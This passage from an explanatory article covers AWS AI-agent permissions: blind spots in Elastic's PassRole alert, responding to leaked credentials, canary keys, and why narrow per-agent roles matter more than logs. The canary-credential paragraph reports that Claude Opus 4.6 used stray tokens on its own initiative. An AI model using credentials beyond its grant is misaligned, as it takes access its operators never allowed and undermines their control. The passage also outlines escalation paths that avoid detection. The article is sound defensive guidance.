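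The rule exempts CloudFormation, so it won't detect a stronger role that someone attaches that way. It also doesn't cover someone later replacing an existing runtime's role, or a caller using an interpreter that already has a strong role, as in Sonrai's demonstration. An account with no alerts may still contain all of these paths.

If the alert is genuine, Elastic advises suspending the caller's iam:PassRole permission, deleting the resource and replacing the role's credentials. A caller may have copied the temporary credentials to another computer, where they would still work after the resource is deleted. An administrator can block them by denying every request from sessions that began before a chosen time.

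Hartman recommends another kind of alarm, the canary credential, which is a fake key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A company can leave one where an agent might find it and revoke the agent's other credentials if it tries to use the key. This should produce far fewer false alarms than Elastic's rule. It could also catch an assistant that uses stray tokens on its own initiative, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Because an assistant can do this without an attacker's involvement, an attempt to use the key shows only that the agent has exceeded its authority, and Hartman goes too far in calling it an "unambiguous" sign of compromise.

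### Why narrow permissions still matter

According to Head Topics, AWS compares an agent's identity to a digital employee badge. A badge identifies its holder, but someone still has to decide which doors it opens. KBY Technologies likewise says that an agent under a broad role has all of that role's access, whatever its identity is called. The AgentCore starter toolkit's roles were an earlier example, since they were separate but equally broad.

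Separate identities are still useful because they make narrow permissions practical. When four agents share one role, the role needs every permission that any of them uses. With separate identities, a company can remove database access from three agents and leave it for the fourth. If it assigns identities without narrowing permissions, all four can still delete the database, and the only gain is a log of which one did it.

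If an agent is limited only by its user's access, one that works for an intern can do little, but one that works for an administrator can do almost anything. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta of AWS: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." Under that principle, the administrator's agent also needs a limit that the agent can't raise and that doesn't rise with the administrator's seniority.

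Logs and alerts come too late to serve as that limit. CloudTrail usually takes a few minutes to deliver a record, and Elastic's rule runs every five minutes. The attacker in Sysdig's case was running code with administrator permissions after eight minutes. An agent that already has permission to use a stronger role can do so within seconds, before anyone receives an alert. The record can then help the company find out what happened, withdraw the credentials and remove the path, but it can't restore deleted data or undo a password leak.
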